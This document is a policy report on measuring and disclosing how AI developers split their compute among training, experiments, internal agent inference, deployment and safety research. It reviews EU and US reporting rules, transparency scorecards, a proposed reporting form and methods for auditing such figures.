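The bigger difficulty is deciding what to count. Finke points out that a blog post on a company's front page differs from a paper in an index. Commenters on a cross-posted version of *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* add that Anthropic publishes many safety posts only on a separate alignment blog, which the count missed. Google DeepMind publishes a lot of science unrelated to language models, which lowers its safety share.

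Developers also keep most of their research on improving language models secret, but are freer to publish safety work. Suppose a company has 20 safety projects and 80 capability projects, and publishes 16 of the safety projects and 8 of the capability projects. Safety makes up 20% of its projects but 67% of its publications. If the company later publishes 24 capability projects instead of 8, safety's share of its publications drops to 40%, though its research hasn't changed. Something like this might explain Anthropic's decline, and Finke suggests that the company's capability teams may simply have become more vocal.

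Even a complete list of publications would be a poor guide to compute, because a paper can describe anything from a small experiment to a training run that took months. Finke calls the AI Safety Index, from the non-profit Future of Life Institute, a much better version of the exercise. In its 2025 editions, outside experts graded companies on several dozen indicators, including their published safety research. The grades draw on much broader evidence than titles, but no one can convert them into a share of compute.

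### Does more compute mean more safety?

A company could use a great deal of compute on safety research and learn very little, or do valuable work with only a few chips. Anthropic said of its own 6% figure that safety research usually needs less compute than training frontier models, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). The 6% could therefore understate how much of the company's effort goes to safety. The share of research staff working on safety would be a useful second figure, though it has the same boundary problem.

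The main argument for reporting compute anyway is that outsiders have a better chance of checking it than most other inputs. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, quotes Anthropic as calling it "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research and development. The total is easier to verify than the part labelled safety, because that label depends on what each job was for.

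The Superalignment team published research, including a December 2023 paper on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one of Kahn's sources said that a lack of compute held back the team's more ambitious ideas. A developer could disclose such a shortage by publishing how much compute its safety researchers asked for and how much they got. OpenAI's quarterly budgets and flex requests should have left records of both.

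## What laws and transparency scorecards ask developers to report

None of the main AI laws in Europe or the United States requires developers to report how they split their compute. The EU comes closest by requiring figures for training compute and energy, but these cover one model at a time and go only to regulators. California and New York use training compute to decide which companies to regulate, but don't require those companies to report compute figures. The most detailed questions are in a voluntary scorecard, the Foundation Model Transparency Index. Its latest edition includes questions about how much compute went into research and how a company divided it between teams, but few companies answer them.

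### Training compute and energy in the EU

The EU AI Act has special rules for general-purpose AI models, which include large language models. Article 53 requires their developers to keep technical documentation and provide it on request to national authorities or the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. Under Annex XI, the documentation must include the compute used for training (for example, in FLOP), the training time and the model's known or estimated energy consumption. Developers of free, open models don't have to provide this unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk.

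The Act presumes systemic risk when a model's cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that level, or of learning that the model will reach it. The Commission is supposed to publish a list of these models, but the list doesn't have to say how much compute each one used. These duties began in August 2025, with penalties from August 2026. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) observe in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* that the Act requires little public transparency from model developers.

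A Code of Practice written by thirteen independent experts gives companies a standard way to comply. Its Model Documentation Form has entries for training time, training compute and training energy, and for the methods used to measure them. It also has an entry for the compute the model needs for a stated inference task, such as producing a certain number of tokens. To calculate a year's inference compute, a regulator would also need to know how much work the model does in that year.

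The Code's safety chapter also requires companies whose models pose systemic risk to give the people responsible for managing that risk enough staff, money and compute. It doesn't set an amount or require companies to report one, so a company in the position OpenAI was in with its Superalignment team would not have to disclose what share of its compute the team received.

In July 2025 the Commission also published guidelines on which compute counts as training. In general, compute counts if it contributed to the finished model's capabilities. This includes pretraining, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data for the model, even though generating data is technically inference. Evaluations that only measure the model do not count. Trial runs that help a developer choose settings but add nothing to the final model's parameters or data also seem to be excluded.

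That exclusion matters a great deal for research compute. For example, development took 82% of the Olmo 3 project's H100-hours. A regulator who received only the training figures for the released models would miss most of those hours and would learn nothing about the compute used to serve customers or run research agents.

For the runs that count, developers' figures should be much more accurate than outside estimates. The guidelines let developers estimate training compute from either the hardware they used or the model's size and the amount of training data, provided the result is accurate to within about 30%. By comparison, Denain and Wu's estimates varied by a factor of more than two because of uncertainty about utilisation alone.

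The public may never see these better figures. The Code only encourages companies to consider publishing what they document, so a company could comply fully and still score zero on the index's nine items about compute. OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral have all signed the Code, and Wan and colleagues found that none of them publicly disclosed any of those items. But the index team gathered most of its information before the Code took effect, so this isn't evidence that signing makes no difference.

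### How American rules use compute

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of "frontier" models, which it defines as models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Its strictest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and, with each new frontier model, a report summarising their risk assessments. Developers have to know their training compute well enough to tell whether the law applies to them, but they don't have to disclose the figure in either document or to anyone else.

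SB 53 requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, normally every three months. The state can keep these summaries confidential. A developer might mention in its summary that agents now run many of its experiments, but the law doesn't require the developer to report how much compute those agents use.

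New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's law. It is due to take effect in January 2027. Large developers will have to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours, and a new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee them. Again, compute helps determine which models the law covers, but companies do not have to report how they divide it.

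Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies that were training, or planning to train, models with more than 10^26 operations. These companies had to describe their training plans, security measures and safety test results. Companies with very large computing clusters also had to report each cluster's location and total computing power.

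The order set the threshold for reporting a cluster at 10^20 operations per second. At the usual 16-bit rating, that is about 101,000 H100 chips, roughly as many as Epoch AI thinks OpenAI had at the end of 2023. The Commerce Department proposed quarterly reports in September 2024 but never made the rule final, and President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. Outsiders estimate the size of the largest clusters from satellite images and power use. If the reports had continued, the government would now have direct figures, but it still would not know what the companies used the clusters for.

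| Rule | Who reports | Compute figures | Who receives them | Published? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, technical documentation | Developers of general-purpose models, with an exemption for many open ones | Training compute, training time and energy for each model | AI Office and national authorities, on request | No |
| EU AI Act, notification | Developers of models above 10^25 FLOP | That the model has reached or will reach the threshold | European Commission | List of models only |
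| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations | None | – | – |
| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | Large developers of frontier models | None | – | – |
| Executive Order 14110, revoked | Developers planning models above 10^26 operations, and owners of large clusters | Training plans, and total computing power of each cluster | Commerce Department | No |

### Proposals from 2026

Several American proposals from the second half of 2026 aim to slow or supervise AI development. A compute split would be useful for most of them, but none clearly requires one.

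The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump in September, is voluntary. Reuters reported in December that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Those standards could require records of compute use, which the auditors would be well placed to examine, but the commitments announced so far cover safety teams and auditors.

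*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators working inside companies. The government could block risky training. Developers might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Enforcing that wait would require some information about internal inference, because an inspector would need to know which models the company's researchers and agents were running. The company would not have to disclose its full compute split, because it could show that it had not used the new model and still keep the rest of its chip use private.

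In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Measuring compute use could well be one of those tools, but the letter does not require developers to report anything.

A draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating became public in October. According to The Next Web, it would not require evaluators to have a licence, and the government could block a model only by proving in court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also override some state laws, although Anthropic said it would rewrite that part. These provisions would do little to fill the reporting gap. If the final version replaced state reporting rules with weaker ones, regulators could get less information about internal use than they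 do now.

### A forecast that depends on the missing split

Regulators who set a compute threshold need some idea of how many models will cross it. Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast this number to the end of 2028 in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, but they had to assume how developers split their compute.

They first project the total compute used for AI, which grows about 4.1-fold a year in their central case, and multiply that total by the share that goes to training publicly released models. They then divide the training compute between models of different sizes, following the pattern from 2017 to 2023, and count the models above each threshold. They run this calculation 1,000 times with different values for growth, the size of the largest model and the balance between large and small models.

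For the second step, they assume that training takes 40% of compute in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. The rest covers inference, experiments and everything else. These shares come from Romeo Dean's compute forecast for the AI 2027 scenario, except that Dean expected the training share to fall to 20% by the end of 2027. Kumar and Manning considered that an aggressive assumption about automation, so they used 30% instead. Their median forecast is that 165 models will exceed the EU's 10^25 threshold by the end of 2028, and 81 will exceed 10^26.

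They also tried a very different split from Epoch AI's GATE model, in which training takes 90% of compute in 2025 and 70% from 2026. The medians rise to 221 models above 10^25 and 105 above 10^26. However, the paper prints exactly the same results for a separate test that gives smaller models more of the compute, so one of the two sets is almost certainly a mistake. The results probably belong to the GATE test, because they show 46 models above 10^25 at the end of 2024, twice as many as the central forecast. Doubling the training compute would cause that increase, but giving more to smaller models would not, and a stronger version of that change produced only 19 models.

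If so, the 2024 count is a rough check on the two splits. Epoch AI's database had 24 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of that year. The central forecast is 23, which fits the 40% share well but not the 90% share. Kumar and Manning suggest that GATE may include experiments in its training share, which would help explain the difference.

But 40% is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's estimate that final training runs took about 7% of OpenAI's compute in 2024, since the forecast's share is also meant to cover only released models. The 40% may match the 2024 count because another assumption is wrong in the opposite direction. For example, total compute might be higher than assumed and the training share lower.

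For later years, changes in the training share of compute matter more than its starting level. If total compute grows 4.1-fold a year, a drop in the training share from 40% to 30% offsets about two and a half months of growth in training compute. A drop from 40% to 10%, which might happen if companies used far more compute for research agents, would offset nearly a year of growth. The number of models above a threshold would then grow more slowly, even if AI development were speeding up across the industry.

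The alternative split keeps the forecast within its existing range of 103 to 306 models above 10^25. Other unknowns, especially how large the biggest model will be relative to the rest, are at least as important as the split. But the range leaves out uncertainty about the split, because all the central simulations use the same 40% and 30% shares. Annual figures from even a few large developers would replace those guesses.

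### The Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores AI companies only on what they disclose, while the AI Safety Index also judges their safety practices. Researchers at Stanford and other universities have published it since 2023. Its latest edition, from December 2025, scores 13 companies on 100 indicators, each worth one point.

Nine indicators are about compute. Seven cover the final training run, including its compute, duration, hardware, energy use, carbon emissions and water use, as well as who supplied the compute. The other two come closer to a split:

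- "Compute usage including R&D" asks for all the compute used to build the model, including experiments.
- "Internal compute allocation" asks how a company divided compute between the teams that built the model and worked on its release. A company without a clear division can estimate the amounts used over the past year.

IBM and Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, scored all nine points. DeepSeek scored four, and Meta and AI21 Labs two each. Alibaba, Amazon, Google and xAI scored one each, for disclosing that they used their own data centres. Anthropic, Midjourney, Mistral and OpenAI scored none. Only IBM and Writer disclosed how much compute they used for the final training run, or how much they used including research. Wan and colleagues point out that companies are most secretive about the models that probably used the most compute.

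These scores predate Anthropic's filing to list its shares and its July 2026 estimate of safety research compute, so Anthropic has disclosed more about its company-wide split than its score of zero reflects. However, the index mostly covers individual models.

The average overall score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, partly because the test was harder: 55 of the indicators were new and only nine stayed the same. Companies also cooperated less. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a summary from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, reports that 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit reports, down from 74% the year before. Some disclosures also disappeared. For example, AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

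IBM's disclosure is a good example, though it still leaves room for interpretation. In Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report*, the company says that the final training run for its Granite 3.0 8B model took 832,102 H100-hours. That is about 11% of the roughly 7.7 million hours used for the whole Granite 3.0 family, including experiments.

The same run's share is higher when measured by cost. IBM estimates that building the 8B model cost $10 million, of which $2 million, or 20%, went to the final pretraining run. The shares differ because the total in hours covers the whole model family, while the cost estimate charges the 8B model only for its portion of the shared experiments. A developer could honestly report either 11% or 20%, so a reader comparing companies would need to know which method each one used.

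The totals in FLOP add less information than they seem to, because IBM measured the operations its chips performed per hour and applied that rate, about 19% utilisation, to all 7.7 million hours. If experiments ran less efficiently than the final run, as they often do, IBM's FLOP figure for research compute is too high, but its chip-hours would not be affected.

IBM uses 37% of its compute for experiments with the mixture of training data, 17% for tuning settings, 16% for pretraining, 16% for post-training and 14% for everything else. Safety is not a category, although the index's own example of a good answer gives safety 15%. IBM also reports that 26% of the staff on its model team work under the director of model safety, so readers would get a very different impression of how much safety work IBM does from its staffing than from its compute. Those staff may need little compute, or IBM may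 count their compute under post-training or "miscellaneous".

Writer's answer is harder to interpret. The company puts the cost of its model at $7 million to $8 million, with $6 million for compute and about $1.5 million for research and development. Wan and colleagues read this as roughly 80% for the final run and 20% for research. Every other final-run share from a developer's own records is much lower, including 18% for Olmo 3 and 31% for BLOOM. Writer may have needed unusually few experiments, but it may also have counted some of them under "compute". The index awards a point for disclosing the number but doesn't require companies to use the same definitions.

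DeepSeek earned the point for internal allocation but not the one for compute including research. It reported using 2.79 million H800-hours to train DeepSeek-V3, nearly all for pretraining, and the index team calculated that turning that model into DeepSeek-R1 took another 147,000 hours. According to Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, the company gave no total that included experiments. A company can therefore get credit for explaining how it allocated compute while leaving out experiments, which were probably DeepSeek's largest use.

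DeepSeek also lost the point for final-run compute because it reported hours instead of FLOP. An outsider can convert the hours for V3 to about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU threshold, by assuming 35% utilisation and using the chip's 16-bit rating. DeepSeek's hours by stage are more useful for understanding a compute split than a single FLOP total, even though the index awards the point for the total.

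The index largely omits compute used after release. It has an indicator for the amount of usage, but Wan and colleagues found that no company gave detailed statistics. The allocation question covers the teams that built and released the model, so answers to it would not show how much compute served customers. The index also has no question about how much compute a company's own agents use.

Even so, the index may affect future laws. The first edition influenced the EU AI Act's transparency requirements and a Foundation Model Transparency Act introduced in Congress, and one of the index's leaders helped write the EU's Code of Practice. The index's two broader compute questions would need only modest changes to cover a whole company over a year.

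### What developers keep disclosing

A company that discloses its compute for one model may not do so for the next, so it is hard to follow a split over time. In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) studied this for 41 open models or groups of models from 17 families. They compared each release with the previous one in its family on 24 pretraining indicators from the index. ChatGPT did a first pass through the documents, and both researchers then checked every score.

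Scores fell in 11 of the 24 comparisons, rose in six and stayed the same in seven. Four of the indicators covered the compute for the final run, including its amount, duration, hardware and supplier. Developers gained points on these indicators six times and lost points ten times. Only two of the 41 entries met the requirement for the amount of compute, while 19 met the hardware requirement and 17 met the supplier requirement.

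The study left out the indicators for research compute and internal allocation, so it does not show whether those disclosures are becoming more or less common. It also excluded closed models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini.

The figure of two out of 41 makes developers look more secretive than they are. Meta reported that pretraining Llama 3.1 took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, but the model got no point because Meta did not explain how it measured or estimated the number. The requirement is reasonable, since a figure without a method is hard to check, but a reader who saw only the score might think Meta had not disclosed the number.

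Islam and Zaman gave Olmo 3 the same total as Olmo 2, 17 out of 24, but it lost the points for final-run compute and for naming its compute supplier. They relied mainly on each model's technical report and the official material directly attached to it, while Morrison and colleagues published Olmo 3's detailed chip-hours in a separate paper. Someone who checks a single document would therefore find Olmo 3 less transparent about compute than Olmo 2, even though its full public record is one of the most complete of any language model.

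## A proposed breakdown of compute use for tracking automated AI research

In March 2026, Chan and colleagues proposed 14 metrics for how far AI has automated AI research and what effects this has. Some are tests of how well models do research tasks. Others use staff surveys, records of how researchers spend their time, or company accounts. For the twelfth metric, the compute split, companies would track how many FLOP they use for pre-training, mid-training (a shorter stage on curated data, like the one in Olmo 3), post-training, evaluation, experimentation, internal inference and external deployment.

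Most of the evidence this metric could provide about automation comes from comparing internal inference with external deployment. Agents that write code and run experiments process a lot of text, so a company that gives them more of its research will use more internal inference. But internal inference also grows when a company hires more researchers or buys more chips. If the whole company doubles, inference for customers should roughly double too, and the ratio of internal to external inference will stay about the same, so a rise in that ratio is better evidence of automation than a rise in internal inference alone.

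The ratio can still be misleading. A popular new product would lower it by bringing in customers, even if agents were doing more of the research. Efficiency gains can also distort it. Suppose a new model needs half as much compute per token, and the company's agents process 50% more tokens. The compute used for internal inference then falls by a quarter, although the agents are doing more work. The ratio corrects for this only if the compute needed for each customer request falls by the same proportion.

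Some automation would barely affect compute use. Chan and colleagues point out that AI could take over nearly all of AI research and still have to wait for people to do one task, such as setting the overall direction. Automating that task might speed up progress dramatically but would probably need few tokens. OpenAI's agents still produced very little high-level planning in August 2026, so this change may still be ahead.

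Chan and colleagues rate the metric's feasibility as moderate to high, because companies probably already track their compute closely to control costs and plan new capacity. A large pre-training run, for example, takes months of planning and needs reserved hardware. Chan and colleagues expect sorting the compute into categories to be harder. A cluster's records may show that a job used 500 chips for six hours, but not whether it was a new experiment or part of a final run. They suggest building one classifier for the jobs that staff submit to a cluster and another for the logs of internal agents and chatbots. Companies organise their research differently, so they might still put similar work in different categories.

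### A change that a two-way split misses

Suppose a developer's compute split changes as follows from one quarter to the next. The figures are invented.

| Use | First quarter | Second quarter |
|---|---|---|
| External deployment | 50% | 50% |
| Final training runs | 10% | 10% |
| Experiments | 30% | 18% |
| Internal inference | 10% | 22% |

A report that separated only customers' use from the company's own would give 50% for each in both quarters. The finer report shows that internal inference more than doubled, and that its ratio to external deployment rose from 0.20 to 0.44. A report that separated only training from inference would show inference rising from 60% to 72%, and many readers would wrongly assume that the company had gained customers.

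Shares alone don't show whether the company ran fewer experiments. If its fleet doubled between the two quarters, the compute used for experiments grew by a fifth, from 30 units to 36, while internal inference more than quadrupled, from 10 units to 44. The report therefore also needs to include total compute.

The breakdown also needs to use the same unit in every report. If the table is in chip-hours, and utilisation is 15% for inference, 20% for experiments and 40% for final runs, internal inference rises from 8% to 18% of operations, which is still more than double. But a company that reported operations in the first quarter and chip-hours in the second would show a rise from 8% to 22%.

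Definitions are a bigger problem, because changing them could produce the same figures even if compute use stayed the same. Suppose that 12 of the 30 points for experiments in the first quarter were reinforcement learning attempts, which Dean and Larsen count as internal inference. If the company switched to their definition, it would report exactly the second quarter's figures without changing how it used its chips.

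The thirteenth metric in the paper, compute's share of all research and development spending, would miss a shift from experiments to agents, because both use compute. It is better at detecting when compute replaces staff. At MiniMax and Z.ai, compute made up about 71% to 75% of research and development spending on compute and staff. Because larger training runs or more expensive chips could also raise compute's share, Chan and colleagues suggest reading the metric alongside the compute split.

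### What Anthropic and OpenAI have published

Anthropic has come closest to adopting the compute metric. In September 2026, it listed compute allocation as one of three measurements for tracking AI development, and Wheatley reports that the company described its methods so that other developers could use them. Its figures cover one week in July. EconoTimes reports that, besides the 6% for safety, AI-driven research and development took about 12% of research and development compute. That figure could cover only the agents' own inference, or it could also include the experiments they launched, which belong in a different category, so treating it as Anthropic's internal inference share would be a mistake.

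Anthropic got a higher figure when it measured research tasks. It sampled about 15,000 of them from its July records, had Claude investigate how staff and AI carried them out, and had a separate Claude model judge how automated they were. By August, Claude was leading about 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February, according to IT之家. The 26% and the 12% can both be correct, since a task can take up much of a researcher's week but use very little compute.

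OpenAI has published more about its use of agents than about how it splits its compute. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that by mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 of inference a day on coding agents, at customer prices. At the 90th percentile, the figure was more than $7,000. Agents did 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour in the research organisation, compared with less than one before June. These figures don't give internal inference as a share of OpenAI's compute. Customer prices also include a margin, and the compute needed for an agent's workday can vary widely between models.

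The same publication has one detailed set of compute figures, which covers reinforcement learning. In August, OpenAI put new security restrictions on work with its Astra model. Over the following week, the chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while those allocated to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the drop. These percentages imply that the Astra class went from about a quarter of these chips to about a tenth, while the total fell by only about 2%. As in the invented example, a report with a single line for reinforcement learning would have shown almost no change.

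Other policy researchers have asked for similar figures. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, published in April, adopted several of the paper's metrics, including the number of researchers and the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. In August, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, asked companies to publish how much compute they actually use for each task, from pre-training to commercial inference.

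### A possible reporting form

Chan and colleagues name the categories but don't provide a form for companies to fill in. The table below is one possible form, filled in with figures from the second quarter of the invented example. The rows are the paper's seven activities and the columns are purposes. The purpose columns let companies report safety research, which can involve several activities and has no category of its own in the paper. All figures are percentages of the compute in use.

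| Activity | Capability research | Safety research | Monitoring and misuse filters | Products and office work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training, final runs | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Mid-training, final runs | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Post-training, final runs | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Experimentation | 14 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 16 |
| Evaluation | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Internal inference | 15 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 22 |
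| External deployment | 2 | 0 | 4 | 44 | 50 |
| Total | 42 | 5 | 5 | 48 | 100 |

Experimentation and evaluation make up the 18% for experiments in the simpler table. The form shows that 17 of the 22 percentage points of internal inference went to research. The other five went to monitoring and to office work, such as sales staff drafting emails, from which a regulator would learn little about automated AI research. The 2% in the external deployment row under capability research is customer use that the company later trained on. Dean and Larsen would track this too, because this compute both serves customers and helps build the next model.

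The total should cover all compute the developer controls, with idle chips listed separately. Models that run on cloud partners' machines should also be listed on their own line.

Chip-hours converted to H100-equivalents would be a more practical unit than FLOP, which the paper suggests, because reporting in FLOP would require a company to measure or estimate utilisation for every job. Each company would publish its conversion ratios.

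A calendar quarter is a reasonable reporting period. It matches company accounts, and a single large training run would distort quarterly figures less than it would a one-week snapshot like Anthropic's. Dean and Larsen suggest reporting every two weeks, which would give earlier warning but make it easier for competitors to tell when a company had started a big run.

Mixed workloads need three rules. Reinforcement learning attempts would count toward the training run or experiment that uses them. Work that improves capabilities would go under capability research even if it also improves safety, as Dean and Larsen propose. Where customers and internal agents share the same chips, the company would split the chip-hours in proportion to the tokens processed for each. If agents accounted for 30% of a server's tokens, 30% of its chip-hours would count as internal inference. This is approximate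 because reading a token usually takes less chip time than writing one.

A separate line for experiments launched by agents would be worth adding. An agent's own inference may use much less compute than the training runs it starts, and the paper's categories would count those runs as ordinary experiments. In the example, experiments use 16 percentage points of compute. If agents launched the experiments behind 10 of those points, agents and their experiments would take 27% of compute instead of 17%. IFP asks for a similar comparison between AI-designed and human-designed experiments. Dean and Larsen's proposal would create the necessary records, since each research job's log entry would identify the agent that started it.

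### Which figures to publish

Chan and colleagues consider the compute split highly sensitive because disclosing it would show competitors how much compute a company has and how productively the company uses it. They recommend that governments set up confidential reporting, possibly combining the figures into industry-wide totals. In a companion post, they also mention outside auditors as possible recipients of the figures. IFP generally prefers public disclosure but would let companies give some particularly sensitive information only to the US government.

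The sensitivity varies a lot between cells, so the form could have a public version and a fuller one for a regulator.

| Part of the form | Public version | Regulator's version |
|---|---|---|
| External deployment and internal inference | Each row's total, as a range | Exact figures for every cell |
| Safety research | Column total | Exact figures for every cell |
| Final runs, experiments and evaluation | One combined total | Each activity separately |
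| Experiments launched by agents | Share of all experiments, as a range | Exact amount |
| Total compute | Once a year | Every quarter, by type of chip |

The public version combines final training runs with experiments because competitors could otherwise estimate the size of the next model. OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 was about 1.74 million H100-equivalents. If OpenAI disclosed that final runs took 10% of a fleet that size for a quarter, a competitor could work out that the runs used about 380 million H100-hours, roughly twice the estimate for GPT-4.5. Outsiders don't need a separate figure for final runs to see whether agents are taking over research.

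Industry-wide totals would protect companies better, but they could hide the change that matters most, a sharp rise at one developer. Suppose five developers of equal size each use 10% of their compute for internal inference. If one raises its share to 22% and the others stay the same, the industry average rises only to 12.4%. A regulator would still see the individual figures, but the public would have little reason to notice the change.

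Confidential access already has a precedent in METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic gave METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, a private version of its risk report and a large amount of other unpublished data. Anthropic could redact non-public information from the review, but METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted material. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but thought they had plausibly crossed the early warning threshold for automated research. A regulator could publish conclusions about compute on similar terms, without releasing the figures.

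### Trade secrets, relabelling and cost

IFP considers the commercial risks manageable. It argues that leading American and Chinese developers probably already know most of the general technical facts, such as how performance improves with compute. But competitors may well not know how a particular company divides its own chips. For company-level figures, IFP instead argues that the public interest in automated research outweighs commercial sensitivity. This argument is more convincing for internal inference than for the split between pre-training and post-training, from which competitors would learn more about how a company builds its models than the public would learn about automation.

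Publishing ranges reduces the risk but gives readers less information. With ranges five percentage points wide, internal inference in the example would go from "10% to 15%" to "20% to 25%". Readers could tell that it had risen by at least a third, but not that it had more than doubled. Publishing the figures late has a similar drawback. Claude went from leading less than 1% of Anthropic's research to about 26% in six months, so with a six-month delay the public would have been reading February's figure in August. A delay of one quarter seems a reasonable limit, with the regulator getting the figures sooner.

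Companies might also relabel work to look better. Chan and colleagues worry that companies could understate automation for fear of government intervention. Companies would be more tempted to do this if the figures had consequences, such as a limit on the share of compute available to AI research agents, which EconoTimes reports Anthropic has discussed. A company under such a limit could label some of its agents' work "evaluation", or pay another company to run the agents.

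Dean and Larsen think a company could move work to outside compute or misclassify capability research without anyone deliberately lying. They want companies to state explicitly that they have done neither. They would put the disclosure in the safety framework that California already requires, then move it as soon as possible to financial reports or another channel where misreporting carries real penalties.

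Fixed definitions would make relabelling harder, but companies will sometimes have good reasons to change them as their research changes. A company that changes a definition should recalculate the previous quarter's figures under the new one, as accountants often do. In the reinforcement learning example, the apparent doubling of internal inference would disappear, because the revised first-quarter figure would be 22%, the same as in the second quarter.

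The more precise the form has to be, the more work it takes to fill in. Classifying every job would take a lot of work, but if a few large jobs use most of the compute, as in Kyutai's Moshi project, a company could label those individually and sample the rest. Anthropic has already used Claude to classify thousands of research tasks. Shared chips add some work, because the company has to record whose tokens each server processed. It probably does this for customers already, since it bills them by the token. A revenue threshold, like the one for the strictest duties in California's law, could exempt small developers.

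There is less agreement on whether reporting should be compulsory. IFP opposes a law requiring companies to report this kind of information. It hopes that employees and industry bodies can bring back the openness of earlier years, when OpenAI published GPT-3's architecture and training method. OpenAI says companies should have to publicly track their progress toward AI that builds better versions of itself, but it doesn't specifically call for them to disclose how they split their compute.

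Voluntary disclosure has a weak record so far. By IFP's own account, companies disclose most of this information in a limited way or not at all. A company that can choose when to report will also be tempted to stop when the figures become awkward. Requiring companies to file the full form confidentially would deal with that problem while keeping the most valuable details from competitors, so it is easier to justify than requiring them to publish everything.

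## How a reported split could be checked

A developer that reports its compute split is claiming that the total includes all the compute it used, and that it has correctly reported each workload's activity, such as training or inference, and purpose, such as safety research or a commercial product. Suppliers and auditors hold good evidence about the total, and measurements of power and network traffic can help check activity. Nearly all the evidence about purpose is inside the company, and someone has to read it and make a judgement.

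### Payments, bills and meters

Payments are the easiest part of the total to check. Auditors compare a company's recorded expenses with its contracts, invoices and bank payments, and can ask suppliers to confirm the amounts they charged. If a developer left a large cloud contract out of its compute report, the payments would still have to appear in its accounts. A supplier's filing, like the SpaceX document that revealed Anthropic's contract, gives investors a second figure to compare.

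An audit can only roughly check how a developer used its compute. An auditor may have to ask how the developer divided the cost of chips that served both customers and research, but doesn't need to know whether the research chips were training a model or running agents. An audit also misses compute that the developer didn't pay for, such as cloud partners' machines.

Cloud companies have better records of how much compute is used. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that these companies keep records for regulators and check what their largest customers are doing. It finds that cloud companies already collect much of the information this would require.

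| Record | What it helps to check | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| Type of hardware and hours of use, for billing | Total compute | All cloud companies |
| Power use and traffic between machines | Total compute and activity | Cloud companies, which collect it for maintenance |
| How hard each chip's processor and memory are working | Total compute and activity | Some cloud companies |
| Code, data and training settings | Activity in detail, and sometimes purpose | The customer |

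Customers would find it very difficult or impossible to alter cloud companies' billing records. Multiplying the number of chips billed by the hours billed for each gives the most compute a customer could have used. Suppose cloud companies billed a developer for 100 million chip-hours in a quarter, and the developer's own job logs add up to 90 million. The other 10 million were either idle or missing from the logs, and the developer would have to show which.

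A power meter could help check how many chips were busy. For example, a site might have 10,000 chips that each draw 1.45 kilowatts when busy (Epoch AI's figure for an H100 and its share of other equipment) and an assumed 0.5 kilowatts when idle. If the developer logged 7,000 chips as busy and 3,000 as idle, the site should draw about 11.7 megawatts. A reading of 13.5 megawatts would suggest that nearly 2,000 of the chips logged as idle were working.

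However, how much power a busy chip uses depends on its job. If busy chips at this site used 15% more power than assumed, the expected reading would be 13.2 megawatts and most of the discrepancy would disappear. Jobs can differ by far more than 15%. In one stage of Olmo 3's training, the chips that updated the model used about a fifth as much energy per hour as the chips that generated text. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists predicting a workload's power use as an unsolved research problem.

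A developer that rents from several cloud companies is harder to check, because each supplier sees only part of the total. Heim and colleagues want suppliers to report in a standard way so that a regulator can combine their records. They would apply the same rules to companies that supply their own compute, such as Google. Such a company's own records would then be used to check its report, so a regulator would probably also want figures from its electricity suppliers.

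### Telling training from inference

Large training runs look different from inference, even to someone who can't see the code. In 2024, Heim and colleagues expected a frontier training run to keep tens of thousands of chips busy at a fairly constant rate, with regular patterns of traffic between the chips and little traffic to the internet. A service that answers customers exchanges data with the internet all the time. In six interviews, cloud companies said they often already collect this kind of information to improve their services.

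Researchers have trained classifiers to recognise workloads from such signals. Heim and colleagues cite one that reached 95% accuracy at distinguishing AI workloads across ten model architectures, using a 2022 dataset of more than 3,000 jobs. They doubt it would be as accurate in a commercial data centre, where software and hardware vary much more than in these tests.

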